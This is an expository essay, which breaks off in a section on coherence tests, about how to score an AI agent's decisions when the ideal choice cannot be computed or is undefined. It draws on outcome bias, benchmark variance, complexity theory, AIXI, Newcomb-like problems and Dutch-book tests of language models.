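# How to judge an AI agent's decisions when the ideal decision cannot be computed or is not defined

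## What a score for decisions compares

An AI agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Most current agents are language models connected to tools. They read a request, run a search or a program, read the result, and continue until they finish or run out of time. People now give agents work in which the choices matter, such as repairing software or buying stock for a shop, so they need a way to judge how well an agent chooses. They usually use a score, which compares the agent's decisions with a correct answer, another agent's decisions, or the best choice anyone could have made. In decision theory, the classical standard for comparison is the choice with the highest expected utility. For much of the work people want agents to do, nobody can work out what that choice is, so evaluators have to use another standard, and there are several rival proposals for it.

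### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent's environment is whatever produces its observations and the consequences of its actions. For a coding agent, that means the files, the terminal and the programs it runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a run as a series of steps. At each step, the model receives the record of everything so far and generates a response, which may include a tool call. The environment then returns a result, which is added to the record for the next step.

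An agent's policy is the rule that leads from the record to the next action. The rule need not be written down. In a language model it is implicit in billions of numerical weights, and it usually involves chance, so the same record can lead to different actions. The policy also depends on the scaffold, the software that feeds the model its record and carries out its tool calls, which is why Bjarnason and colleagues count a model and its scaffold as one agent. A score therefore applies to the model and scaffold together. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, the ranking of the scaffolds reversed when the researchers changed the model.

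Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, given the goal. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose an agent that orders stock for a shop must pick one of two suppliers. Supplier A always delivers, and the order earns $40. Supplier B is cheaper, but less reliable. There is a 90% chance that its goods arrive and the order earns $60, and a 10% chance that they never arrive and the shop loses $50. If utility is measured in dollars, A is worth 40 and B is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 50 = 49, so B is the better choice.

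Now suppose the shop is nearly broke, a loss of $50 would close it, and the owner considers closure as bad as losing $200. B drops to 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 200 = 34, and A becomes the better choice. Only the utility has changed, not the probabilities or cash flows, so anyone grading the agent's choice has to specify the utility first.

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys how the field uses the word "rational" and finds no single definition that serves every purpose. The strictest definition it lists is perfect rationality, which requires an agent to maximise expected utility with every action. A policy that did this with no limit on computation would be the ideal, but the survey concludes that this is not a realistic goal in most environments.

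### Good decisions and good outcomes

In the first version of the shop, ordering from B is the right decision even though one order in ten ends in a loss. An owner who stopped using the agent after such a loss would be blaming it for bad luck.

People readily judge a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short medical cases and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 percent of the people who have it. The physician made the same decision with the same information in both versions of the case, but the average rating was 0.85 when the man lived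 and −0.05 when he died.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Their ratings of the decision differed between the two endings by roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was somewhat smaller but still present among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

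Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew from what the judge also knows. If the judge cannot see what the surgeon saw, a patient's death is some reason to suspect that the surgeon overlooked something. Everyone can also estimate the probabilities from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. But a judge who already knows the probabilities makes a mistake by also counting the outcome.

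Language models can make a version of the same error about their own work. Some agents write "lessons" after each run and read them before the next. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 artificial tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. In the log, the better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. Both had enough past runs that one more failure could not change which was better. The better tool then failed once, by chance. A model wrote a lesson from the failure, and a fresh session of the same model, given the full log, picked a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh session picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time with that lesson in memory, and 0.4 percent of the time with an irrelevant note in its place.

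Most of the effect that Nakayashiki measured came from tasks whose log did not include a statement that failures were independent. A reader of those logs could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken, so switching was not clearly a blunder. When the log included the statement, the effect fell from about 18 percentage points to about 4, and this remaining effect is harder to excuse.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but it takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose one agent makes bets that win 90 percent of the time and another makes bets that win 80 percent of the time. If each runs once, the probability that both win or both lose is 0.74, and in that case the evaluator learns nothing about which is better. The probability that the worse agent wins and the better one loses is 0.08. Even after 100 runs of each, the standard error of the difference between their success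 rates is 5 percentage points, so the true gap of 10 points is only two standard errors.

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate tool use, distinguishes Y, the outcome of one run of an agent on a task, from μ, the expectation of Y over runs. A claim about how well the agent does on that task is a claim about μ.

On real benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the gap between the two is large enough to matter. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times through the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, for a total of 60,000 runs. The share of problems solved in a single pass differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst passes, depending on the agent. Developers often announce improvements of two or three points. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which in theory removes the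 randomness from its choice of words, did not eliminate the variation, because the systems that run large models introduce small numerical differences. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text and ended up with different strategies.

One of these agents solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt, 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 percent on all five. The 52.9 percent figure is the relevant one for someone who can check the result and try again. Someone who uses the agent repeatedly, with only one unsupervised attempt each time, should look at the 15.5 percent figure instead.

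Smaller differences between agents take more runs to detect. On the single task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, detecting the upgrade to a better model would take about 21 runs of each model. Telling the scaffolds apart on the same model would take between 39 and 113.

### The three parts of a score

With enough runs, the evaluator gets a reliable measured value. To turn it into a score for decisions, the evaluator also needs a standard to compare it with and a way of combining the two, which may be a difference, a ratio or a rank.

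A coding test with known answers is the simplest example of all three. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real bug that programmers have already fixed. The agent sees a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it solves the problem only if its own fix passes every hidden test. The measured value is the number of problems solved, the standard is solving them all, and the score is the ratio. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) uses 100 tasks written by working engineers. The engineer's reference solution scores 1 and the untouched code scores 0, with partial credit in between. Over five runs each, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3 percent of the reference solution's score and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 63.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

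The standard is trivial here because somebody has already done the job, but it can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4 percent of them. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail. The company had been recommending SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, but five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken too. Engineers can find and fix such faults, though, because for each problem there is a fact about whether the repair works.

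By contrast, nobody has a reference solution for running a business for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* is a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and is scored on its bank balance after a year. The best possible result depends on thousands of connected choices about prices, stock and haggling with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat the agent. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, which would put Astra at about a quarter of that amount. The estimate is for one good strategy, and the best one may earn much more.

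Without a standard, what remains is rank, and rank can flatter. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with real money. All fifteen lost some of it. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000 to start with, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at $203 and Gemini 4 Neon at $256. Astra made no sales at all. An agent that left the money in the bank would have beaten all three. So Astra's result is first by rank, $89 below the standard of doing nothing by difference, and 91 percent of the starting capital by ratio. (A ratio of its profit to the profit from doing nothing does not exist, since that would mean dividing by zero.)

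The choice of combination can also decide who wins. Here are two imaginary agents on two jobs for which, for once, the best possible earnings are known:

| | Small job (best possible: $10) | Large job (best possible: $1,000) | Total shortfall | Average ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | $10 | $900 | $100 | 0.95 |
| Agent Y | $5 | $1,000 | $5 | 0.75 |

Y is far better when the agents are scored by difference, X is when they are scored by ratio, and they tie by rank, with one first place each. The scores disagree even though both agents faced the same standard and every measurement was exact. Someone who wants the most money should hire Y. Someone who expects mostly small jobs and wants each done about as well as possible has a reason to prefer X.

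### The agent's problem and the evaluator's

The agent has to find a good action with the information and time it has. This is easily confused with the evaluator's problem, which is to tell which of two agents decides better.

The evaluator's problem is often easier than the agent's. Whoever built the shop simulation knows that supplier B delivers nine times in ten, while the agent has to guess this from a few emails. The evaluator can keep the answer hidden from the agent, replay the same year a hundred times, or compute for a week on a choice the agent had to make in seconds. The evaluator can also find out which of two agents earns more on average in that simulation without knowing the best policy, by running both many times and comparing the averages.

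In other ways the evaluator is worse off. It sees the order to supplier B but may not see what the agent believed about B, just as Baron and Hershey's judge lacks the surgeon's information. A poor result may also come from a test that does not suit the agent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi borrow from psychology the distinction between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Outside a simulation, the evaluator also cannot repeat the same situation. Andon Labs cannot rerun the same 77 hours of the holiday market to see whether Astra's caution would work again.

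The choice of a standard depends on whether it is meant to guide an agent or to evaluate one. An agent can't follow the advice "pick whatever turns out best" without seeing the future, but an evaluator looking back over a finished run can sometimes calculate exactly what would have turned out best and measure how far the agent's result fell short. "Maximise expected utility" may be sound advice in principle, but it doesn't help an evaluator who can't work out which action does so. That evaluator can still rank two agents by their average results, but needs a standard to judge whether either of them decides well.

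What, then, may serve as the standard when the ideal is unavailable, whether because computing it would take too long, because no program could compute it, or because the problem does not define one? There are six main candidates:

- A coherence test checks whether the agent's own beliefs and choices agree with one another, as the axioms of probability and utility require.
- Resource rationality is the best trade-off between the quality of decisions and the cost of the computation behind them.
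- Ecological rationality is the fit between a decision rule and the structure of the environment in which the agent uses it.
- The competitive ratio is the worst ratio, over all possible inputs, between the agent's result and the best result open to someone who knew the whole future in advance.
- Regret is the difference between what the agent obtained and what a stated comparison policy would have obtained.
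- A reference score is a result that an evaluator can actually get hold of, such as that of a human expert, a simple program or doing nothing.

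## Three ways the ideal standard fails

An evaluator's options depend on why the ideal decision is unavailable. If it takes too long to compute, a faster computer helps, though usually less than one would hope. If no program can compute it, a faster computer can only improve the approximation, and if no ideal decision is defined, more speed doesn't help at all.

### Intractable: the shortest delivery route

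Suppose the shop's agent also plans deliveries, and the owner wants the shortest round trip that visits every customer. This is the travelling salesman problem. The ideal is precisely defined and the agent knows all the distances, so a program can find it by measuring every possible route. With 10 customers there are 10!/2 = 1,814,400 routes (driving a route backwards doesn't change its length), and a computer that measures a billion routes a second needs about two milliseconds. With 20 customers it needs 39 years, and with 30 it needs about four million billion years.

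A cleverer method avoids most of this work. If the van has served Anna, Ben and Carla and is now at Carla's door, the order in which it served Anna and Ben no longer affects the rest of the trip, so the program can keep the shorter order and discard the other. This method takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n customers. At a billion steps a second, 20 customers take less than half a second, 40 take about 20 days, and 60 take about 130,000 years. A computer a million times faster would still need 48 days for 60 customers, so the extra speed adds fewer than 20 customers to what can be solved in 20 days.

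Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a "yes" answer, given suitable evidence. "Is there a route shorter than 500 km?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a route can add up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and so are many timetabling and staff-scheduling problems. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems or proved that none exists. Doing either would settle whether P equals NP.

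An evaluator can easily confirm that the agent's route is 480 km long. But confirming that it is the shortest requires ruling out every other route, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in all cases.

Until October 2026, many complexity theorists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n basic statements can each be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. An example of a clause is "Anna works on Monday, or Ben works on Monday, or Carla does not work on Tuesday". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, so a better algorithm could lower the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n.

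OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the main factor in the algorithm's running time as 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)). Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers posted simpler ones within days. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

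An NP-hard problem therefore need not take exponential time, since 3-SAT is NP-hard and does not. But this doesn't help someone who has to route a van. The new algorithm handles 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses. Rewriting a travelling salesman problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and the best methods for routes still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, as Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity. Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size.

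P versus NP remains open. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the refutation, then raised it by a point when Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related algebraic conjecture (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

An evaluator who can't compute the optimum might accept something close to it, but how close a fast method can get depends on the problem. For routes on a flat map, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that a fast method can come within any chosen percentage of the shortest, although the work grows steeply as the percentage shrinks. Other problems are harder to approximate. For example, a manager might want to split the staff into two shifts so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible work apart. (Mathematicians call this Max Cut. If three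 people all quarrel with one another, the best split separates two of the three pairs.) A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 percent of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, and it implies similar limits for a family of other optimisation problems.

OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that OpenAI's paper also proves the limit for Max Cut directly. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee the manager more than about 87.8 percent.

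These limits apply to guarantees that cover every possible case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that approximate solutions often do well in practice with far less computation than the worst case would need. In 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest, though no known method was guaranteed to do that for every set of 85,900 points in a practical amount of time. An evaluator who picks the test cases can therefore use ones with a known optimum, and better computers make more such cases available.

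When nobody can compute the optimal decision, judging an agent against it can make a sensible agent look bad. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between 0.6 for certain and the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. In Bayesian decision theory, an agent holds probabilities, revises them as evidence comes in and maximises expected utility. The theory also assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every mathematical truth. Such an agent knows the digit and bets only if it is 1. As far as anyone knows, all other agents can do no better than to treat the digit as a coin toss worth 0.5, so they should take the 0.6.

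Over many such bets on different remote digits, the omniscient agent would average 0.8, the sensible agent would average 0.6, and an agent that always bets on the digit would average 0.5. An evaluator who used omniscience as the standard would conclude that the sensible agent fell short by 0.2 and might look for a mistake it hadn't made.

### Uncomputable: Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

A program can find the shortest route in a finite number of steps, but the best-known attempt to define one ideal for every problem requires a calculation that no program can complete.

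In the original shop example, the agent knew that supplier B delivers nine times in ten. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such figure, yet it needs some probabilities to start from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to assign them. The agent considers every computer program that might be generating its observations and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, and a 30-bit program gets 2⁻³⁰, about a million times less. The agent then discards the programs whose output conflicts with what it observes, so the simplest explanations that still fit the evidence carry the most weight.

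Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent, adds actions and rewards to this. AIXI gives weights of this kind to all computable environments, updates them as observations arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the whole collection. Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a score for any policy π:

Υ(π) = sum over environments ν of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

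Here V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Genewein and colleagues note that another agent may well beat AIXI in a particular environment, but none beats it on the weighted average.

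No program can compute these weights. To show that the shortest program for a sequence has 30 bits, you have to show that no shorter program produces it. Some of the shorter ones will still be running after a year, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, in every case, whether another will ever finish. A better computer could approximate the ideal more closely by running more candidates for longer. But the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation for small gains, and there is no general way to calculate how far their results are from the ideal.

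Leike and Hutter (2015) observe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a simple program could score almost as well as AIXI. Because distant rewards count for little, the program needs only a lookup table of AIXI's responses for the first k steps, if k is large enough. Any computer with enough memory could follow such a table, but there is no general procedure for working out what to put in it.

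Even if someone had the table, the ideal would still depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or universal machine in the theory's terms, because that choice affects how long each program is. This hardly matters for prediction. One machine can imitate another with an interpreter of fixed length, so switching machines changes program lengths, and the number of wrong predictions, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit holds for agents that act.

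In a toy version with only two environments, policy X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while policy Y earns 0.5 and 1.0.

| | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A (programs of 1 and 3 bits) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Machine B (programs of 3 and 1 bits) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

Policy X is more intelligent than policy Y on machine A but less intelligent on machine B, even though the policies and their performance in both environments have not changed.

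With the full collection of environments, the reversal can be almost as large as the scale allows. Take any computable policy, such as "always do nothing". Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, which they call "hell". They then choose the weights so that AIXI starts out almost certain that it is in this environment. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees what it would have seen without the threat, so no observation ever reduces its belief in hell. If that belief is strong enough, AIXI values any deviation at less than 0.01, and it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

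An AIXI built this way can be made to imitate any computable policy, however bad, and can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it.

Leike and Hutter concede that these machines are contrived, but they know of no principled way to exclude them. Requiring the chosen machine to run an ordinary machine's programs with only a short interpreter would not exclude the machine in the example with 0.01, which needs an interpreter of only 7 bits. Requiring the reverse, that the chosen machine be easy to describe on the ordinary one, would need a definition of "ordinary". Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily they imitate one another, but found that the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

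Experience corrects a bad starting point only for predictions about what the agent actually sees, because an agent that never tries an action gets no evidence about it. A variant that explores more does get this evidence, but it has to try actions that it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

Dropping the weights doesn't help either. Without them, we can still test whether a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. Whenever a rival does better somewhere, there is another environment that rewards the original policy's choice and punishes the rival's.

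This ideal fails as a standard in two ways. More computing power can improve the approximation of the score on a given machine, but it can't determine which machine to use. Two evaluators who chose different machines could rank the same agents in opposite orders without either making an error.

### Undefined: when the agent is part of the problem

AIXI is defined once someone chooses a universal Turing machine, but in other problems "maximise expected utility" has either no consistent meaning or several.

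Oesterheld and colleagues give an example called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent is a program that chooses between two options. Option a₀ always pays 0.5. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, so it knows what its own program will choose. If the program chooses a₀, then a₁ is worth 1. If it chooses a₁, then a₁ is worth 0. Either way, the agent takes the option that is worth less, so no such agent can comply with Bayesian decision theory.

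Yet an evaluator who compared results could easily see that a₀ is the better choice. A program that takes a₀ gets 0.5, a program that takes a₁ gets nothing, and no program ever gets the 1. The difficulty comes from asking which option has the higher expected utility given the facts, because the facts include the answer.

Having the agent toss a coin removes the contradiction only if whoever makes the offer can't copy the toss, and with software they often can. Suppose the agent takes a₀ with probability p, and the payoff of a₁ depends on a separate run of the program with its own coin. Then a₁ is worth p. At p = ½ both options are worth 0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and it earns 0.5 on average. But an agent with p = ¾ would earn more, ¾ × ½ + ¼ × ¾ = 0.5625, even though it breaks the rule. With a₁ worth 0.75, under the rule it should take a₁ every time.

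More computing power would not help, because the argument already assumes the agent has unlimited knowledge. Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption and require only that an agent learn, over many such offers, to take a₀ and expect 0.5. They concede that the example is extreme, but the same elements are present whenever two agents try to predict each other.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has more than one candidate for the ideal decision. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

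Under evidential decision theory, the agent should choose the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had taken only the closed box, the million would be 99 percent likely to be there, so that choice is worth $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what its action causes, and its action can't change whether the million is already in the box. If the probability that the million is there is q, taking only the closed box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

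The expected utility formula given earlier is the evidential version if one reads P(outcome | action) as an ordinary conditional probability. The two theories agree about the shop's suppliers, because nobody has adjusted the deliveries to a prediction of the agent's choice. If utility is measured in dollars, they disagree in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate, because evidential theory then favours taking only the closed box.

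Defenders of the evidential answer note that people who take one box mostly leave rich. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has rewarded these one-boxers for being predictable in a certain way, and that a friend who could see into the closed box would always advise taking both. The two sides agree on every fact, including what each kind of agent will earn. If an evaluator scored agents on their earnings to stay neutral, a causal theorist would object that the comparison is unfair, since most of the one-boxers faced a full box and most of the two-boxers an empty one.

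Accurate predictors of people are rare, but anyone with a copy of a piece of software can predict it by running it, and two AI agents may be copies of the same model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an identical copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent following causal decision theory defects, because it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does. An agent following evidential decision theory cooperates, because the copy will do the same and 3 is better than 1.

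Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential answer for agents that regard themselves as part of the world they predict. They argue that similar agents behave similarly, so an agent that ignores the similarity predicts badly. A causal theorist can accept the prediction and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

In 2024 Oesterheld and four other researchers published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems and tested language models on it. Decision theorists would all agree on the answers to some of the questions and disagree on others. Models varied a good deal in their attitudes, and those that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential theory. This correlation can't settle which theory is right. An evaluator can mark answers to the uncontroversial questions right or wrong, but marks on the others would record the evaluator's own position.

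Decision theory can also fail to pick an answer when the agents are quite dissimilar. Suppose two shops' agents must each choose a delivery platform without communicating. If both choose platform A, each shop earns $10. If both choose B, each earns $6, and if they choose differently, neither earns anything. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent could gain by changing its choice alone. Both choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent switched to A alone, its shop would earn nothing instead of $6.

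An agent should choose A if it thinks its partner will choose A with a probability above ⅜, and B if the probability is lower. But the partner's choice depends on what it expects the agent to do, and the theory does not determine what either should expect. A computer could list all the equilibria of this game instantly, but the agent would still need a reason to expect one of them. For two sensible strangers, A is probably the obvious choice. If everyone in town already uses B, however, an agent that chooses A will earn nothing, and the evaluator will have to decide whether the agent made a bad decision or was unlucky in its partner.

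### Undefined: when nobody can list the possibilities

Expected utility is a sum over outcomes, so someone has to list the outcomes first. Leonard Savage gave the theory its standard axioms in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His framework assumes that an agent starts with a complete list of the possible states of the world and knows the consequence of every act in every state. He called such a simplified setting a small world, and summed up the method with the proverb "Look before you leap". Applying it without limit would mean choosing one plan for an entire life, in full detail, at the outset. Savage thought this ridiculous, and considered even a picnic or a game of chess too complex for the method.

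The ideal standard fails for different reasons in his two examples. The rules of chess define every possible game, so a sufficiently powerful computer could find the best move, but the computation is intractable in practice. Nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic, a kind of situation that later writers call a large world.

The shop's choice of supplier looked like a small world because the example allowed only two things to happen with supplier B. In reality B might deliver counterfeit goods, or go bankrupt after taking the payment, or do something that nobody at the shop has thought of. One can add a state called "something else", but it needs a probability and a utility like any other. Give it 2 percent, taken from the 90 percent chance of a good delivery, and let u be its average utility. In dollars, supplier B is now worth

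0.88 × 60 − 0.10 × 50 + 0.02 × u = 47.8 + 0.02u

Supplier A is still worth 40, so B is the better choice only if u is above −390. The decision depends on whether the possibilities nobody has thought of are, on average, worse than losing $390. An owner may have a hunch about that average, but by assumption can't list those possibilities to calculate it. Bayesian updating doesn't help, because it only moves probability between possibilities the owner has already listed.

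An agent that runs a real business is normally in this situation. A simulation such as *Vending-Bench 2* is a small world for its developers, because the code determines everything that can happen, but it is a large world for the agent, which sees only emails and a bank balance.

A better computer lets the agent consider a longer list before it acts, which often helps, but no amount of computation will show that the list is complete. AIXI is in effect an attempt to complete it by including every computable environment, but no program can carry out the resulting calculation. Because AIXI is therefore not computable itself, the list still leaves out any environment that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI therefore cannot model itself, or another agent of its kind, as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues widen the list to allow for such agents, using a mathematical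 device called a reflective oracle, but the agents they describe are still idealisations.

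## Testing whether an agent agrees with itself

An evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes prove that an agent has made a mistake. If a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance that it won't, at least one of those numbers is wrong, whatever the weather turns out to be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for such contradictions in systems whose answers people can't grade, either because the system is better than they are or because nobody knows the answer yet. They found a chess program that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

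An agent is coherent if its beliefs and choices do not contradict one another. Coherence is an attractive standard when the ideal decision is unavailable, because an evaluator can test for it using only the agent's own answers.

### What coherence requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the best-known requirements for preferences in the 1940s. Under transitivity, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Under independence, an agent that prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The other two requirements are more technical. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and no outcome can be infinitely better or worse than another. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

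*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, a philosophy paper, has an example of a sensible-looking rule that breaks transitivity. In a simplified version, a buyer choosing between two cars picks the safer one if their prices are within $1,000 of each other, and the cheaper one otherwise.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

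This buyer prefers car A to car B and car B to car C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer prefers C to A.

Suppose an agent with this rule has ordered car A. The dealer offers to change the order to C for a $10 fee, and the agent accepts because it still saves $1,190. The dealer then offers to change C to B for $10, and B back to A for another $10. The agent accepts both offers and ends up with its original order and $30 less. The dealer can then repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

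Ordinary purchases can reveal the same fault. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a consumer buys one basket of goods for 11 when a second basket would have cost 8. At different prices, the same consumer buys the second basket for 9 when the first would have cost 7. Buying each basket on the other occasion would have cost a total of 15 instead of 20. An evaluator could look for such patterns in the orders a shop's agent places, but would have to rule out that the shop's needs had changed between orders.

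For beliefs, the central axiom is additivity. If two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the probabilities of a small fall and a small rise were 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but the probability of a small move in either direction was 0.8167.

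Suppose the model traded at these prices, with each winning bet paying $100. A trader buys the bets on a small fall and a small rise for $78.33 in total, and sells the model the bet on a small move for $81.67. If the stock makes a small move, the trader collects $100 and pays out $100. Otherwise, no bet pays out. The trader keeps $3.34 either way. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

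Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, which is about 1.1 cents here ($3.34 on bets of $300). They show that this number is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, meaning that changing each of the three probabilities by about 0.011 would remove the contradiction, but changing them all by less would not.

### Coherence tests on language models

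*STEER* was an early benchmark for all this. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) listed 64 "elements of rationality", from arithmetic to decisions on behalf of a group, and wrote tests for 49 of them. GPT-4 Turbo generated multiple-choice questions from their templates, at difficulty grades from 1 to 13. Among the 14 models they tested, all now long out of date, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat random guessing. GPT-4 Turbo came first, but although it did very well up to grade 5, it did no better than chance from grade 9.

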